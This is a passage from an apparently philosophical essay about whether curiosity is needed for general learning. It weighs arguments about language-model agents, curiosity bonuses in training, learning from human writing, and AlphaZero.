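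Amayuelas and colleagues consider the objection that a model's predictions improve as it reads more about its surroundings. They accept that this may count as learning, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses the improvement when the text leaves its memory. This reply is less convincing for systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and they say only that curiosity has not been demonstrated in these systems. They suggest offering an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. They did not run this test, which resembles the choice between two levers that researchers gave rats.

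If they are right about current agents, the practical claim is doubtful. Language models can do well on a very wide range of tasks, and one chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. A defender of the claim might reply that these models aren't general learners yet, because they retain so little of what they learn while in use. As with the goldfish, that reply is fair only if the defender's definition of a general learner doesn't already include curiosity.

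Two unknowns prevent a firmer conclusion. First, outsiders don't know exactly which rewards companies use to train their leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet train directly for skill at choosing experiments. Some published training methods do include what their designers call a curiosity bonus, but Amayuelas and colleagues object that these methods mostly reward a model for producing unusual text, not for finding anything out. Second, training could still have produced a drive that nobody intended or that a company has not disclosed.

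The models also learned from the writing of curious humans. They may have acquired the results of human curiosity without the drive, much as a recruited bee learns where flowers are without searching for them. They may also have absorbed some of the drive, since a model that predicts what a curious person would write next has to represent curiosity in some way. If they have only the results, they are evidence that an individual learner doesn't need to be curious. But they would leave open the weaker claim that somebody has to be curious before there is enough knowledge for an incurious learner to use.

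To test that weaker claim, researchers would need a learner that had never seen human records and had no known reward for gaining information. AlphaZero, which taught itself from the rules and the results of its own games, meets both conditions, but it can only play board games.
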